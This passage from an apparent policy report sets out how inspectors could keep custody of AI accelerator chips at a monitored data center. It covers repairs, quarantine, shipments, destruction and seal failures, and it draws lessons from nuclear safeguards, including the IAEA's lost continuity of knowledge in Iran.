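If technicians broke a single-use seal for every swap, inspectors would have to check 9,100 seals a year in the upper case, more than a third of the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. In the middle case, they would have to check about a tenth of the IAEA's number. Swaps would account for at most a little over half of the 16,700 cage openings a year that the monthly assumption implies. Work on power supplies, drives and cables would have to account for the rest.

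The number of chips being moved is a bigger problem than the number of seals. Technicians swap whole trays, so each broken accelerator leaves the cage with three that probably still work. In the upper case, 75 working chips would leave their cages each day, and the total would pass the goal quantity of 103 on the second day.

Failures also tend to recur in the same machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions from jobs, although operators sometimes excluded a server because it was slow or as a precaution. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with an accelerator three times in ten months. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers.

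This makes it harder for inspectors to judge a cage that technicians keep opening. An operator who wanted repeated access to one rack could claim it had a persistent fault, and such claims would often be true. One useful rule would be to retire any tray after its third removal, which would also be sensible maintenance.

### How inspectors follow fuel through a running reactor

Nuclear inspectors already know plants where operators replace items without stopping. Most power reactors shut down for refueling, and inspectors can then check the fuel in the open core, but a CANDU reactor refuels while it runs. Its fuel bundles, each about half a metre long, lie in hundreds of horizontal tubes, and nobody can go in to count them. Remotely operated machines clamp onto both ends of a tube, and one pushes in fresh bundles while the other receives the used ones.

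According to Whitlock, work on a solution began in the late 1970s with support from Canadian researchers. Designers included core-discharge monitors and bundle counters in the standard plant. The monitors detect used fuel as it leaves the core, and the counters record bundles on their way to the spent fuel bay, where inspectors can reach them again. If the machines took eight bundles out of the core and only seven arrived in the bay, the two records would not match. The IAEA describes the general aim as making sure that material follows predetermined routes and that inspectors account for it at the correct points.

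A data center could copy the layout of these checks by counting trays as they leave the cages and again as they enter the repair area. The number that left should equal the number that arrived plus the number still on carts. The counts would be less reliable than at a reactor. Used fuel is so radioactive that a detector registers it through a wall and nobody can handle it unshielded, while a technician can open a tray on the way and take an accelerator. Inspectors therefore have to check the accelerators' identities at both ends and keep the route between them short and in view of cameras.

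### One failed tray, from work order to new seal

Suppose an accelerator in rack 642 starts producing memory errors. Before anyone opens the cage, the operator files a work order that gives the slot, the fault and the four identities from the item list. The order goes to an electronic mailbox, where the operator can't change it later.

The inspectorate's software then queries the device keys of all four accelerators while the tray is still in its slot, because a key check can't tie the chips to that slot once the tray is out. Many faulty accelerators should still be able to answer. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers replacing accelerators that repeatedly fail to swap a bad row of memory for a spare one, and a chip in that state may well still run. If an accelerator has dropped off its connection, a reboot may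 bring it back long enough for the query.

Next, the software picks a replacement at random from the sealed spares, so that the operator can't prepare one with dummies inside and then choose it. The technician takes the spare to the cage, opens the electronic seal, and pulls out the failed tray in front of the camera. After installing the spare, the technician checks for leaks, which the vendor RDP calls for after every intervention. This check should come before the technician closes the seal, because otherwise a dripping coupling would mean opening it again.

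A cart takes the failed tray to the repair area without leaving the cameras' view. There, a technician opens the tray at a bench under an inspector's supervision. The inspector reads the markings on all four accelerators, then seals the tray and places it in quarantine.

| Step | Evidence it leaves | Discrepancy that could reveal a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Work order | Time-stamped entry with slot, fault and four identities | An opening without an order, or a fault missing from the rack's own records |
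| Query before removal | Four signed answers | A key that belongs to another slot, or no answer after a reboot |
| Opening the cage | Seal log, faster pictures | An opening longer than the job explains |
| Removal | Pictures, and the minute when four keys stop responding | Eight silent keys instead of four, or a second tray on the cart |
| Replacement | The spare's seal record, and four new signed answers | A broken seal, or a key that isn't on the list of spares |
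| Move to quarantine | Pictures of the cart, label scans at both ends | A gap in the pictures, a detour or a late arrival |
| Reading at the bench | Photos of four markings | A marking that differs from the earlier answers, or fresh marks on screws and cold plates |
| Item list | Corrections that identify the entries they replace | A total that changes |

The last row is simple arithmetic. If the site has 100,008 accelerators in its racks and 2,000 in sealed spares, the total is 102,008. After the swap, there are still 100,008 in the racks, with 1,996 in sealed spares and four in quarantine, so the total is unchanged.

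The procedure is weakest when an accelerator is dead, because it can't sign anything and inspectors can check only its markings. An operator could declare a healthy accelerator dead, remove it on the way to the bench and substitute a burnt-out chip with forged markings, which would look just like the listed one. Taking 103 chips this way within 90 days would require 103 false failures. In the middle case, inspectors would expect about 600 failures in that time, give or take 25, so another 103 would stand out. In the upper case, they would expect about 2,240, give or take 47, and the increase would be much easier to miss. Because failures cluster, the real variation would be larger in both cases. A site with reliable hardware is therefore easier to monitor.

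### Spares and quarantine

The number of trays in quarantine is the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one stays, so trays accumulate if repairs are slow. With a 30-day wait, about 750 trays (roughly 3,000 accelerators) would be in quarantine in the upper case and about 200 trays (roughly 800 accelerators) in the middle case. Three quarters of these accelerators would probably be in working order.

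The operator may have little control over how long repairs take. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 new accelerators, reports that repair times depended mainly on the outside servicing schedule. Inspectors should give the quarantine room the same priority as a store of working chips, even if the label says "failed", and monitor it with a seal on each tray, two cameras and regular counts.

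Operators keep widely different numbers of spares. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers out of 63. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports four spares alongside the 60 servers in use, with one swapped in whenever hardware failed. Cui and colleagues project that large systems would need 5% to 20% more machines than the work requires. At 5%, the illustrative site would have 1,250 spare trays instead of the 500 that the 2% recommendation implies.

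The location of these spares matters a lot for custody. Spares on a shelf are switched off and easy to carry. Spares in complete standby racks, inside sealed cages, can respond to key queries like any other chip. The operator can bring them into use through software, without opening a door. Salpekar and colleagues describe reserving a few standby accelerators so that a job doesn't have to wait for replacements. The operator would do this to save time, but it would also let inspectors keep most spares behind seals until someone has time for the physical repair.

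A repaired tray should go back into the store as a new item. If a technician replaced one of its two boards, the tray now contains two of its old accelerators and two others. Inspectors should read all four identities, run a performance test and apply a new seal. The item list has to track individual accelerators rather than trays, or the old tray number will soon refer to the wrong chips.

### Who has to be there when a cage opens

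An inspector could attend every opening. This gives the best evidence, because someone from outside reads the chips' identities and watches the technician work. But every repair, day or night, then depends on an inspector being available.

Alternatively, the operator could open the cage alone under camera, since the IAEA already lets operators handle electronic seals. Repairs could start immediately, but inspectors can't identify a chip from pictures, so they would also have to examine a sample of the swaps.

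They should choose this sample after the technician has closed the cage and the failed tray is in quarantine. If an inspector turned up at random during repairs, an operator could simply do an honest repair on that occasion and steal on another. Choosing afterwards removes this option. Suppose the operator fills 26 failed trays with dummies to obtain 104 chips, and inspectors closely examine one quarantined tray in ten. The chance that at least one of the 26 is in the sample is

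$$1-0.9^{26}\approx 94\%$$

This exceeds the 90% goal if the examination exposes every dummy. Taking one chip from each of 103 trays would be riskier for the operator, who would have less than one chance in 10,000 of keeping every dummy out of the sample. Trays would have to stay in quarantine, perhaps for two weeks, until inspectors had chosen the sample.

Another possibility is to save up repairs and open each cage on a fixed day every four weeks, with an inspector present. The rack's design should allow repairs to wait. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) explains that each of the rack's 72 accelerators is linked to all 18 of its switch chips. If one tray fails, the other 68 accelerators should therefore stay connected. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes optical switches between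 racks that route around failures.

| Arrangement | Jobs an inspector attends or examines per year, upper case | Same, middle case | Trays idle while they wait for a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector at every opening | 9,100 | 2,450 | Few, if an inspector is always on duty |
| Operator under camera, one in ten examined afterwards | 910 | 245 | Very few |
| A window every four weeks for each cage | 2,200 | 1,500 | 350 in the upper case, 94 in the middle case |

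Batching saves less in the middle case because a cage would have only about one failed tray per window. The table leaves out windows with nothing to repair. Batching also reduces computing time. In the upper case, about 1.4% of the trays would be idle at any moment. At $4 million per rack, those trays would be worth around $77 million. This would be a noticeable interruption to the facility, and Baker counts interruptions among the direct costs of inspection.

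With a fixed date, the operator also knows weeks ahead when a cage will open, and several identical trays would come out together. Inspectors could lock each cage's failed trays in a single cart, so nobody would have to tell the trays apart in the pictures.

The best choice probably depends on the failure rate observed in the first few months. If there are 25 swaps a day, doing them in windows with an inspector present would cut visits by three quarters. At seven a day, letting the operator work under camera and examining the quarantined trays afterwards looks better. Either way, inspectors should be free to attend any opening. Cankaya's proposal is stricter than both because it calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the data center and which devices they touch during maintenance.

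### Leaks and other emergencies

Technicians should not have to wait for an inspector in an emergency, such as coolant leaking onto a live busbar. They would cut the power, open the cage and do whatever is necessary, and the operator would report the opening within a set time, say 30 minutes. The seal and the camera would record the opening as usual.

Technicians might remove wet trays before anyone could query their keys, so the identity check would have to happen afterwards. Inspectors would count the cage's 144 tray positions, query every chip that still ran, and match the removed trays to the empty slots. Wet trays would go to quarantine as usual, except that technicians would open each one at the bench before moving it to storage, because the missing query makes a substitution easier.

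A staged leak would be good cover for a theft, but a real leak leaves traces that are hard to fake. The coolant level or pressure drops, the leak detector under the rack goes off, and the operator has to top up the system afterwards. Inspectors can compare records of these events with the operator's report. They can also count how often each site reports a leak. Cooling faults caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in the later Meta job. Liquid-cooled racks may have more faults, but a site that declared an emergency leak every week would need to explain why.

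A hall-wide cooling failure is harder to handle, because technicians might open all 29 cages in an afternoon, leaving about 16,700 chips unsealed at once. The operator should close the hall's outer doors to everything except people and tools until the cages are shut again, so that any missing tray must still be inside.

### Returns to the manufacturer

The operator cannot do some repairs itself. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring vendor repair. If compute trays failed at these rates, the illustrative site would have 500 to 1,250 failed trays a month, and many of them would have to leave the site.

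With 25 trays a day going back to the manufacturer and each away for 30 days, about 3,000 accelerators would be outside the building at any time, 29 times the goal quantity. The number would be higher if the trays crossed a border, because they would have to clear customs. RDP warns that customs clearance for a spare tray can turn a four-hour repair into a two-week outage.

The simplest remedy is for the manufacturer to run a workshop inside the monitored area and send its technicians there. If that's impossible, the operator should return only the failed accelerator or board and keep the working ones on site. The manufacturer would then be part of the custody system, checking the identity of each chip that arrives and keeping it on its own item list. A replacement would arrive as a new chip with its own identity, and the list would link it to the old one. Any chip that hadn't been returned,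 or destroyed in front of a witness, by an agreed date would count as missing.

### Shipments between sites

An operator may also move chips between its own data centers. Inspectors at the sending site would read the chips' identities, watch the crates being closed, apply passive seals and send the list directly to their colleagues at the receiving site. Swapping a single crate of 25 trays would divert nearly a full goal quantity.

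Nuclear accountants compare the shipper's records with the receiver's measurements and investigate the difference, which should be zero for chips. During the journey, the crates need a separate "in transit" status so that no chip appears on two lists or on none. Inspectors at the receiving site would check the seals, count the trays and open a random sample, then install a few of those trays and query their keys. The truck would have an agreed route and a latest arrival time. Its tracker would help only if the crates stayed on the truck, so the seals are still necessary.

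Inspectors should also ban shipments during an inventory, so that the operator can't present the same chips at both sites.

### Replacing a whole hall

When a new generation of hardware arrives, the operator may want to clear a hall of 232 racks. Removing the trays one by one would require inspectors to follow 4,176 items. It would be better to clear the hall one cage at a time and, if the manufacturer permits it, to move complete racks with a seal across the front and back of each. Inspectors would then follow 232 items.

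Inspectors have to do the last inventory of the old racks while the racks still have power. They would query every key and run a short performance test on each rack, then open a random sample of trays. They would have to check about 370 accelerators, each in a different tray, for a 90% chance of finding at least one of 103 dummies among the hall's 16,700 chips. Getting the same assurance after the operator disconnects the racks would take much more work.

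New racks would go through the same procedure as a first inventory, starting from the manufacturer's shipping records. A barrier should separate old and new racks in the same hall, because a truck that delivers new equipment could also bring in dummies to replace the old equipment. The operator wouldn't have to keep the whole hall closed until every rack was installed. According to Google's paper, starting with its fourth generation of chips, the company put each rack of 64 into production as soon as staff had installed and tested the chips and cables. A site with a similarly flexible network could hand over cages one at a time as they were finished, and inspectors could seal each cage on the day its chips go into use.

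### Witnessed destruction

Inspectors have to certify the destruction of retired and broken chips before the chips come off the item list, unless the operator stores them until they are obsolete. At the illustrative site, which retires 20,000 chips a year, a weekly destruction session would cover about 385 retired chips, plus those that had failed.

The most obvious way to cheat is to destroy dummy chips and keep the real ones. If an operator shreds 103 dummies and receives certificates for 103 listed chips, those chips are permanently removed from the records and won't be included in later inventories. The identity check immediately before destruction therefore matters more than the shredding itself. Inspectors would break the seal on each crate themselves, run a key query and a performance test on every chip that still works, and let nobody touch the chips between testing and shredding.

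Dead accelerators can't take the test, but inspectors could cut open a random sample to confirm that they contain the right silicon, since the owner no longer needs them intact. This would expose cheap dummies, but not real burnt-out chips that the operator had bought elsewhere. To catch those, inspectors would have to rely on the listed chip's history. If it answered a query in its slot, reported a plausible fault, and then stayed under seal from the bench to the shredder, a substitution could have happened only on the way to the bench. If inspectors had lost track of the chip for a week in between, they would have much weaker evidence that no one had swapped it.

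The chips would go through the shredder one at a time in front of a camera. Inspectors could weigh each batch before and after, which would show if someone had secretly taken one or two chips. The shredder has to break both the processor and its memory stacks into pieces too small to reuse. The operator would correct the item list only after that, with an entry that names the chip, the session and the inspectors who watched.

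## When a seal is broken or a camera stops

Some of the seals and cameras at the illustrative site will fail without any theft. A cart may snag a seal's fiber, a lamp may burn out, or a recorder may crash. Inspectors then can't show that the chips behind a door stayed there, and they have an anomaly to resolve. The IAEA points out that such an anomaly does not necessarily mean that someone has removed nuclear material, and it settles the question by verifying the material itself. Similarly, Bernd Richter writes in *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives* that these devices exist to register anomalies, not diversions, while inspectors are away.

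### Working through one failure

Suppose that cage 91 holds 576 chips, and the camera for its aisle goes dark at 02:15 on a Sunday. At 02:40, the electronic seal on the cage's rear door records an open loop, and no work order explains it. A patrol arrives at 03:10 and finds the seal's fiber snapped and the door shut.

Inspectors should first preserve the evidence. A guard stays at the door while an inspector photographs the broken fiber, copies the seal's log and puts a temporary adhesive seal on the door. For now, the operator must leave the camera unrepaired, hold any trucks, stop the shredder and keep outgoing trays in the hall. If the operator's staff discover the damage first, they should report it at once. The IAEA expects to be told of a compromised seal or camera by the fastest means available, unless it has agreed otherwise with the state.

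The hold on trucks and shredding has a parallel in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's glossary describes a system that compares the operator's declarations with data from safeguards equipment in near real time. When the two match, the system notifies the operator that an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut, may go ahead. A chip site could apply the same rule to every truck and shredding session.

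Next, inspectors work out which chips are in doubt and for how long. If the seal's log is still trustworthy, the period is the 30 minutes that the door was unprotected. If the seal has erased its keys, the period starts at its last validly signed report. With a passive seal, it would start at the last visit, perhaps 90 days earlier. A compromised camera can also lengthen the period, because the IAEA can't authenticate data from equipment if someone has tampered with its security-critical parts. Inspectors would have to disregard the camera's pictures from the earliest time the tampering could have happened.

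Other records can shrink the list of chips in doubt. If every camera in a hall failed for six hours, about 16,700 chips would be in doubt. But if the door seals still worked and showed that only two cages were open during that time, inspectors could concentrate on the 1,152 chips in those cages.

For cage 91, inspectors would look for records that the people in the aisle couldn't have altered. The hall-door cameras show who entered and left. The monitoring software shows whether any chip stopped answering key queries, and the power meters show whether any rack's load dropped. None of these records would be conclusive alone, since a hidden computer can answer for a missing chip and a heater can imitate its load.

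Inspectors should wait until then to ask the operator what happened, because an operator who knows what the records show can invent an explanation that matches them. In this example, the operator replies within a few hours that a cleaner's floor machine tripped the circuit for the aisle lights and then caught the fiber in the dark. Inspectors can check this against the circuit breaker's log, the marks on the machine and the pictures from the hall door.

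Inspectors recount even when there is a good explanation, because a thief could have hired the cleaner. They count the cage's 144 trays, query all 576 keys and open trays to look for dummies. Checking a random sample of 13 chips would give a 90% chance of finding a dummy if there were 103, but only about a 20% chance if there were ten. Opening every tray is therefore worth the effort in a group this small. At an assumed half hour per tray, it would take 72 technician hours, compared with 12,500 for the whole site.

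### Accident, open question or diversion

Once they have finished the recount, inspectors should record one of three results.

| Result | What inspectors have found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The chips match the item list, and evidence from outside the operator's control supports the explanation | New seal, repaired camera, closed file |
| Unresolved anomaly | The chips match but nobody can explain the opening, or inspectors could not check all of them | The file stays open, and inspectors check that cage more often |
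| Evidence of diversion | Chips are missing or false, or someone forged a record, and the operator has no credible explanation | Report to the agreement's governing body |

A missing chip doesn't automatically belong in the last row, because a technician may have put it in the wrong rack or mistyped its number. The operator should get a short, fixed time to find it, perhaps three days. If the chip is still missing after that, the file should go to the governing body, even if the operator asks for more time.

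Treating every unexplained failure as a suspected theft would be just as wrong. Suppose inspectors sealed every rack and 1% of the racks (about 14, holding 1,000 chips) had an inconclusive seal failure each year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of a theft from one rack, and that the theft always leaves a failed seal. Then only about one failed seal in 1,400 would result from theft.

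A seal and a camera that fail on the same day are much stronger evidence of theft than a seal that fails alone. If the camera covering a rack also has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the two fail independently, both would fail by accident on the same day at one of the 1,389 racks about once in 2,600 years. If the chance of a theft in a year is 1% and a thief always disables both, a same-day failure would have a 96% chance of being a theft. The 1% chance of theft is invented, and nobody could measure it for a real state, but the difference between one failure and two would remain large with other plausible values.

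Inspectors should also watch the total number of failures. If failures average 14 a year, chance alone would produce 22 or more in only about 3% of years. A sudden rise may come from a bad batch of fiber, or the operator may be breaking seals on purpose so that inspectors get used to failures before it breaks one to reach the chips.

### Two measures that fail for different reasons

Nuclear inspectors worry most about failed seals when they can't easily measure the material again, as with spent fuel in dry storage casks. If the only seal on a cask fails, the cask may have to be moved to a place where someone can open it safely and check the fuel.

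Inspectorates usually deal with this through dual containment and surveillance, which pairs two measures that can't fail for the same reason, such as a seal and a camera. If one is inconclusive and the other shows that nothing happened, inspectors can rely on the second and leave the cask closed. In the year to mid-2025, the IAEA approved such a system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

The arithmetic looks very attractive for chips. If $N$ racks each have a seal with a yearly failure probability $p_1$ and a second, independent measure with a failure probability $p_2$, the expected number of racks at which both fail in the same year is

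$$E = N p_1 p_2 = 1{,}389 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.14$$

Inspectors would expect such a double failure on about one rack every seven years, compared with 14 racks a year if they relied on the seal alone. That estimate is still too high, because it counts cases such as a seal failing in January and a camera failing in October, which don't leave the rack unprotected at the same time. If inspectors check everything every 90 days and failures are spread evenly over the year, both measures would fail between the same two checks on about 0.035 racks a year, or one rack every 29 years.

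The cages in the proposed layout have 348 door seals. At a 1% failure rate, three or four would fail each year, and each failure would put 576 chips in doubt, or about 2,000 a year in total. That is twice the figure for racks, because each cage has two seals that can fail. A second measure with the same failure rate would reduce the average to about 20 chips a year. In practice, inspectors would go decades without a double failure and then have to recount a whole cage.

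### How a shared cause undoes the benefit

All these small numbers depend on the failures being independent. Let $s$ be the share of each measure's failures that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that both fail at a given rack in a year is then approximately

$$P_{\text{both}} \approx sp + \left((1-s)p\right)^2$$

With $p$ at 1% and a tenth of the failures shared, this comes to 0.108%, or 1.5 racks a year across the site. The shared failures make double failures 11 times as common as they would be if all failures were independent.

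A long power cut is the obvious example. Suppose each of the six halls has a 1% chance per year of a power cut that outlasts the batteries in both the seals and the cameras. An average of 14 racks a year would be left without either measure, the same as if the second measure did not exist. But these failures would come together, with a power cut about once every 17 years that left all 232 racks in a hall, holding some 16,700 chips, in need of a recount.

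Designers can reduce this risk by choosing measures that depend on different things. A camera needs the room lights, while a fiber seal makes its own light and a passive seal needs no power. But seals and cameras may still share a network cabinet, a clock or a software supplier. If a faulty update reaches every recorder on the same night, the site could lose both sets of records. Installing updates on the seals a week before the cameras would be a simple precaution.

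A shared cause can also hide a theft. If a tenth of the failures had a shared cause and happened on the same day, the site would have about 1.4 innocent double failures a year. The chance that a given double failure was a theft would then fall from 96% to less than 1%. A thief could cause a power cut, enter the cage and let inspectors blame the power cut for both failures. The operator should therefore have to explain why the power failed as well as when.

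An insider is harder to design against than a power cut. If the same inspector replaces damaged seals and reviews the footage for a hall, a single bribe could defeat both devices even if they work as designed. The inspector could let someone into a cage, attach a new seal, record it as a routine replacement and attribute the gap in the footage to a lamp fault. Different people, preferably nominated by different governments, should check the seals and the footage, and a third person at headquarters should compare their records.

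Condition reports like those from the IAEA's cameras also make it less likely that both measures will be out of action at once, because technicians can repair a stopped device within a day or two. Without the reports, a device that stops in the first week of a three-month absence stays broken for nearly three months, and the second measure may fail in that time.

### Iran: from withheld recordings to missing ones

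Iran is an example of a state that stopped cooperating, which left a gap in monitoring that lasted for years. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, including its use of centrifuges, in return for relief from sanctions. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Inspectors also had to monitor the production of centrifuge parts, because a state with secretly made centrifuges could build a secret enrichment plant.

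According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency continuously monitored the places and equipment Iran used to make two centrifuge parts: rotor tubes, which are thin spinning cylinders, and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors. It used containment and surveillance to check that Iran was making these parts only for permitted activities. As long as the record was complete, the agency could compare the rotors Iran produced with the centrifuges it installed.

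The full arrangement worked from January 2016 until May 2019, when Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, a year after the United States withdrew from the agreement. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped implementing them altogether.

Under a temporary arrangement, Iran let the cameras and other monitoring equipment keep running but held the recordings, which the IAEA was to receive only if the agreement was revived. In September 2021, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that Iran had not responded to requests for access to the equipment. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, quotes him as saying that the agency's confidence in its ability to maintain continuity of knowledge had recently "significantly further declined". Iran agreed that month to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message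 to Iran*. Inspectors could service the equipment and change the storage media, but the used media stayed in Iran under joint seals.

At that stage, inspectors could still hope to review the missing months and update their count of rotors if Iran handed over complete and authentic recordings. But in June 2022, Iran decided to remove all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the agreement, which ended the recording.

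The IAEA now says that it has lost, and will not be able to restore, continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Inspectors still had access to the enrichment plants until days before the attacks of June 2025, and they knew that more than 20,000 centrifuges were there. But they couldn't tell from this how many other centrifuges or spare rotors Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

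Inspectors could not have answered that question by visiting the workshops later, either. A visit in 2024 would have shown the machines and parts present that day, but not the rotors that had left in 2022. Inspectors could have asked for production logs and purchase records and estimated how many rotors the materials would make. But that estimate would have relied on documents that Iran wrote and kept, and the cameras were meant to check Iran's declarations independently.

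### What the attacks added

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections the day the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency then lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's nuclear material too, including its enriched uranium.

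The agency has said that its knowledge of the centrifuges is beyond recovery. In its September 2025 report, it called for urgent action on the nuclear material but did not say that its knowledge of the material was lost for good, presumably because inspectors can still measure uranium if they can find it. They can weigh a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride and measure its enrichment years after the last visit, then compare the results with their last figures.

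Even so, the comparison might not explain a shortfall. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The other 8 kg is an estimate. If inspectors found 400 kg, they would have to work out whether the bombing had buried or dispersed the rest or Iran had moved it.

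Attempts to restart inspections have mostly failed. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared it terminated in November. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images could not show whether the vehicles carried uranium, and the agency asked for access to the tunnels. Later that month, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In early June, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, the only declared site they had gained access to since the new attacks.

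The board's response has also been slow. On 12 June 2025, a day before the first attacks, it found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. It did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council until September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The UK government (2026) complained that the board had spent over a year giving Iran more time without getting better cooperation. The response would need to be faster for chips, because 103 Blackwell chips could finish the banned training run of $10^{24}$ operations in 90 days, or five such runs in those 15 months.

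Some cooperation continues at Bushehr. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran had helped arrange the delivery of equipment to verify spent fuel there, according to the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News. Inspectors need to verify the fuel before it goes into a new dry store early in 2027. Grossi also told the council that monitoring sites from outside can't replace direct access.

In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that more than a year had passed since the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi proposed gradual steps towards normal inspections, but Iran ruled out regular monitoring under the present circumstances. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, had argued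 in September that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning.

As Tabnak, an Iranian news site that printed the November report, points out, the report does not in itself prove that Iran diverted material to weapons. An unresolved anomaly is not evidence of diversion, but a state can keep it unresolved for as long as it refuses access. An AI agreement should therefore treat refusing access as a violation in its own right, so that other governments can respond without first proving diversion.

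### What inspectors could recover for chips

After a gap in monitoring, chips are easier to account for than Iran's centrifuges in one respect. If inspectors finished the first inventory before the gap and tracked every later delivery, they know how many chips should be there and which ones. A complete recount can then show which of the 100,008 accelerators are still present, provided the tests catch dummies.

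| Question after a long gap | Uranium | Centrifuges | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is here now? | Inspectors can weigh and measure it | Inspectors can count the machines they find | Inspectors can count and identify them |
| Is anything missing? | Partly answerable, if losses in processing or attacks are small | Not answerable if nobody monitored production | Answerable from the item list |
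| What happened to it in the meantime? | Further enrichment is measurable, but a journey and return may leave no trace | Uranium traces may show that a machine ran | Usually not answerable |

The advantage would disappear if the agreement also covered the factories that make chips. If monitoring there stopped for a year, inspectors could later recount every declared data center and find no chip missing, but they still would not know how many unlisted chips the factories had made. Those chips would be uncounted, like the rotors that left Iran's workshops while no camera was recording.

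The last row of the table is the most serious problem for chips. Suppose an operator removes the 576 chips from a cage, uses them at a secret site for 30 days and then puts them back. At 50% utilization, the chips could complete

$$576 \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, nearly twice the limit for a banned training run. Afterwards the right chips would be in the right slots with valid keys, and the recount would be perfect. The operator would have the trained model on a drive somewhere else.

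The chips would probably provide little evidence of the trip. If they keep a count of errors or running hours, inspectors could compare it with the rack's records, but an operator with a month to work on the chips might be able to reset the count. The firmware snapshots that Shavit proposed would be more useful, as long as the operator couldn't delete them.

If the agreement also limits what the chips compute, it can be broken without moving them out of the building. If the devices that monitor workloads stopped in one hall, its 16,700 chips could finish a run of $10^{24}$ operations in about 13 hours. A gap of that length would hardly matter for stolen chips, because moving and reconnecting them would take up most of it. Workload monitors therefore need to be repaired within hours, while a broken cage seal can be left until the next morning if a guard stays at the door.

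Inspectors can at least calculate the worst case. If the seal on one rack fails between two checks 90 days apart, the rack's 72 chips could have completed at most about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations at 50% utilization, which is below the limit. Two such racks could have exceeded it. Inspectors should report this maximum with the result of the recount and add up the maximums across all of a state's sites, since an operator could split one training run across several short gaps.

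Chips can need dual measures for a different reason than nuclear material does. Nuclear inspectors use them mainly where material is hard to measure again. Inspectors can recount a rack of chips in a day or two, but a recount cannot show what the chips did during a gap. A second measure is therefore worth its cost wherever the chips behind a single seal could exceed the training limit before the next check. With checks every 90 days, that includes every cage of eight racks at the site, but not a rack with its own seal.

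## Protecting the operator's secrets and the inspectors' evidence

Every camera, seal and reader at the illustrative site is a piece of foreign electronics in the operator's building. The operator may fear that this equipment will reveal its customers, the design of its clusters or the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model). A faulty reader could also crash a rack that a customer is paying for. The inspectorate worries that people at the site will alter its equipment or feed it false information. In Cankaya's worst case, a government and its companies collude to cheat. Cankaya also assumes that a rival government and its companies want to use the inspections to steal weights, code and training data.

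### Certification and authentication

Arms control specialists test inspection equipment in two ways, one for each side's concerns. Certification assures the host, the side whose site is being inspected, that a device is safe and discloses only the agreed data. Authentication assures the inspectors that the device has not been altered and that its output is genuine.

A device has to pass both tests, and each can undermine the other. The host will want to take the inspectors' device apart, which gives the host a chance to alter it. If the inspectors then recheck the device in private, they could add a hidden transmitter. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes authenticating equipment, and keeping custody of it afterwards, as elaborate and time-consuming.

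One remedy is for engineers from both sides to develop the device together. They agree on what it may measure and disclose, and both sides examine the circuits and the code. This works best for very simple devices. Cankaya reports that researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty can trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips. A factory can sabotage a chip by changing how it distributes the dopants, the impurities that control a semiconductor's electrical behavior, and even an electron microscope would have trouble revealing the change.

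Random selection also helps. Suppose the inspectorate supplies ten identical readers, and the operator picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart in its laboratory. If the inspectorate has bugged one reader, that reader has only a 10% chance of being the one in use. If it has bugged two or more, the operator will take at least one of them apart. When the operator supplies the readers, the inspectors pick which one to use.

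The method is weaker for equipment that the site needs in large numbers. If the inspectorate delivers 202 cameras, the operator can take 20 apart and still have enough for the site. The operator would have a 66% chance of finding at least one bugged camera if ten of the 202 were bugged, but only a 10% chance if one were. These figures assume that the laboratory recognizes any bugged camera it examines.

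Between visits, portable equipment can stay in a cabinet with two seals, one applied by the operator and one by the inspectors. Neither side can open the cabinet without the other finding out, as long as breaking into it leaves visible damage. If either seal has failed, both sides should treat the equipment as suspect and start again with a spare. Cameras have to keep working between visits, so their sealed cores and signatures protect them instead.

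### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway tried many of these ideas in exercises on dismantling nuclear warheads. A host can't let foreign inspectors look inside a warhead, because this would reveal military secrets and might help another country build one. The exercises used two invented countries, Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Luvania, which had none (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). Torland planned to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to follow one of them through the process.

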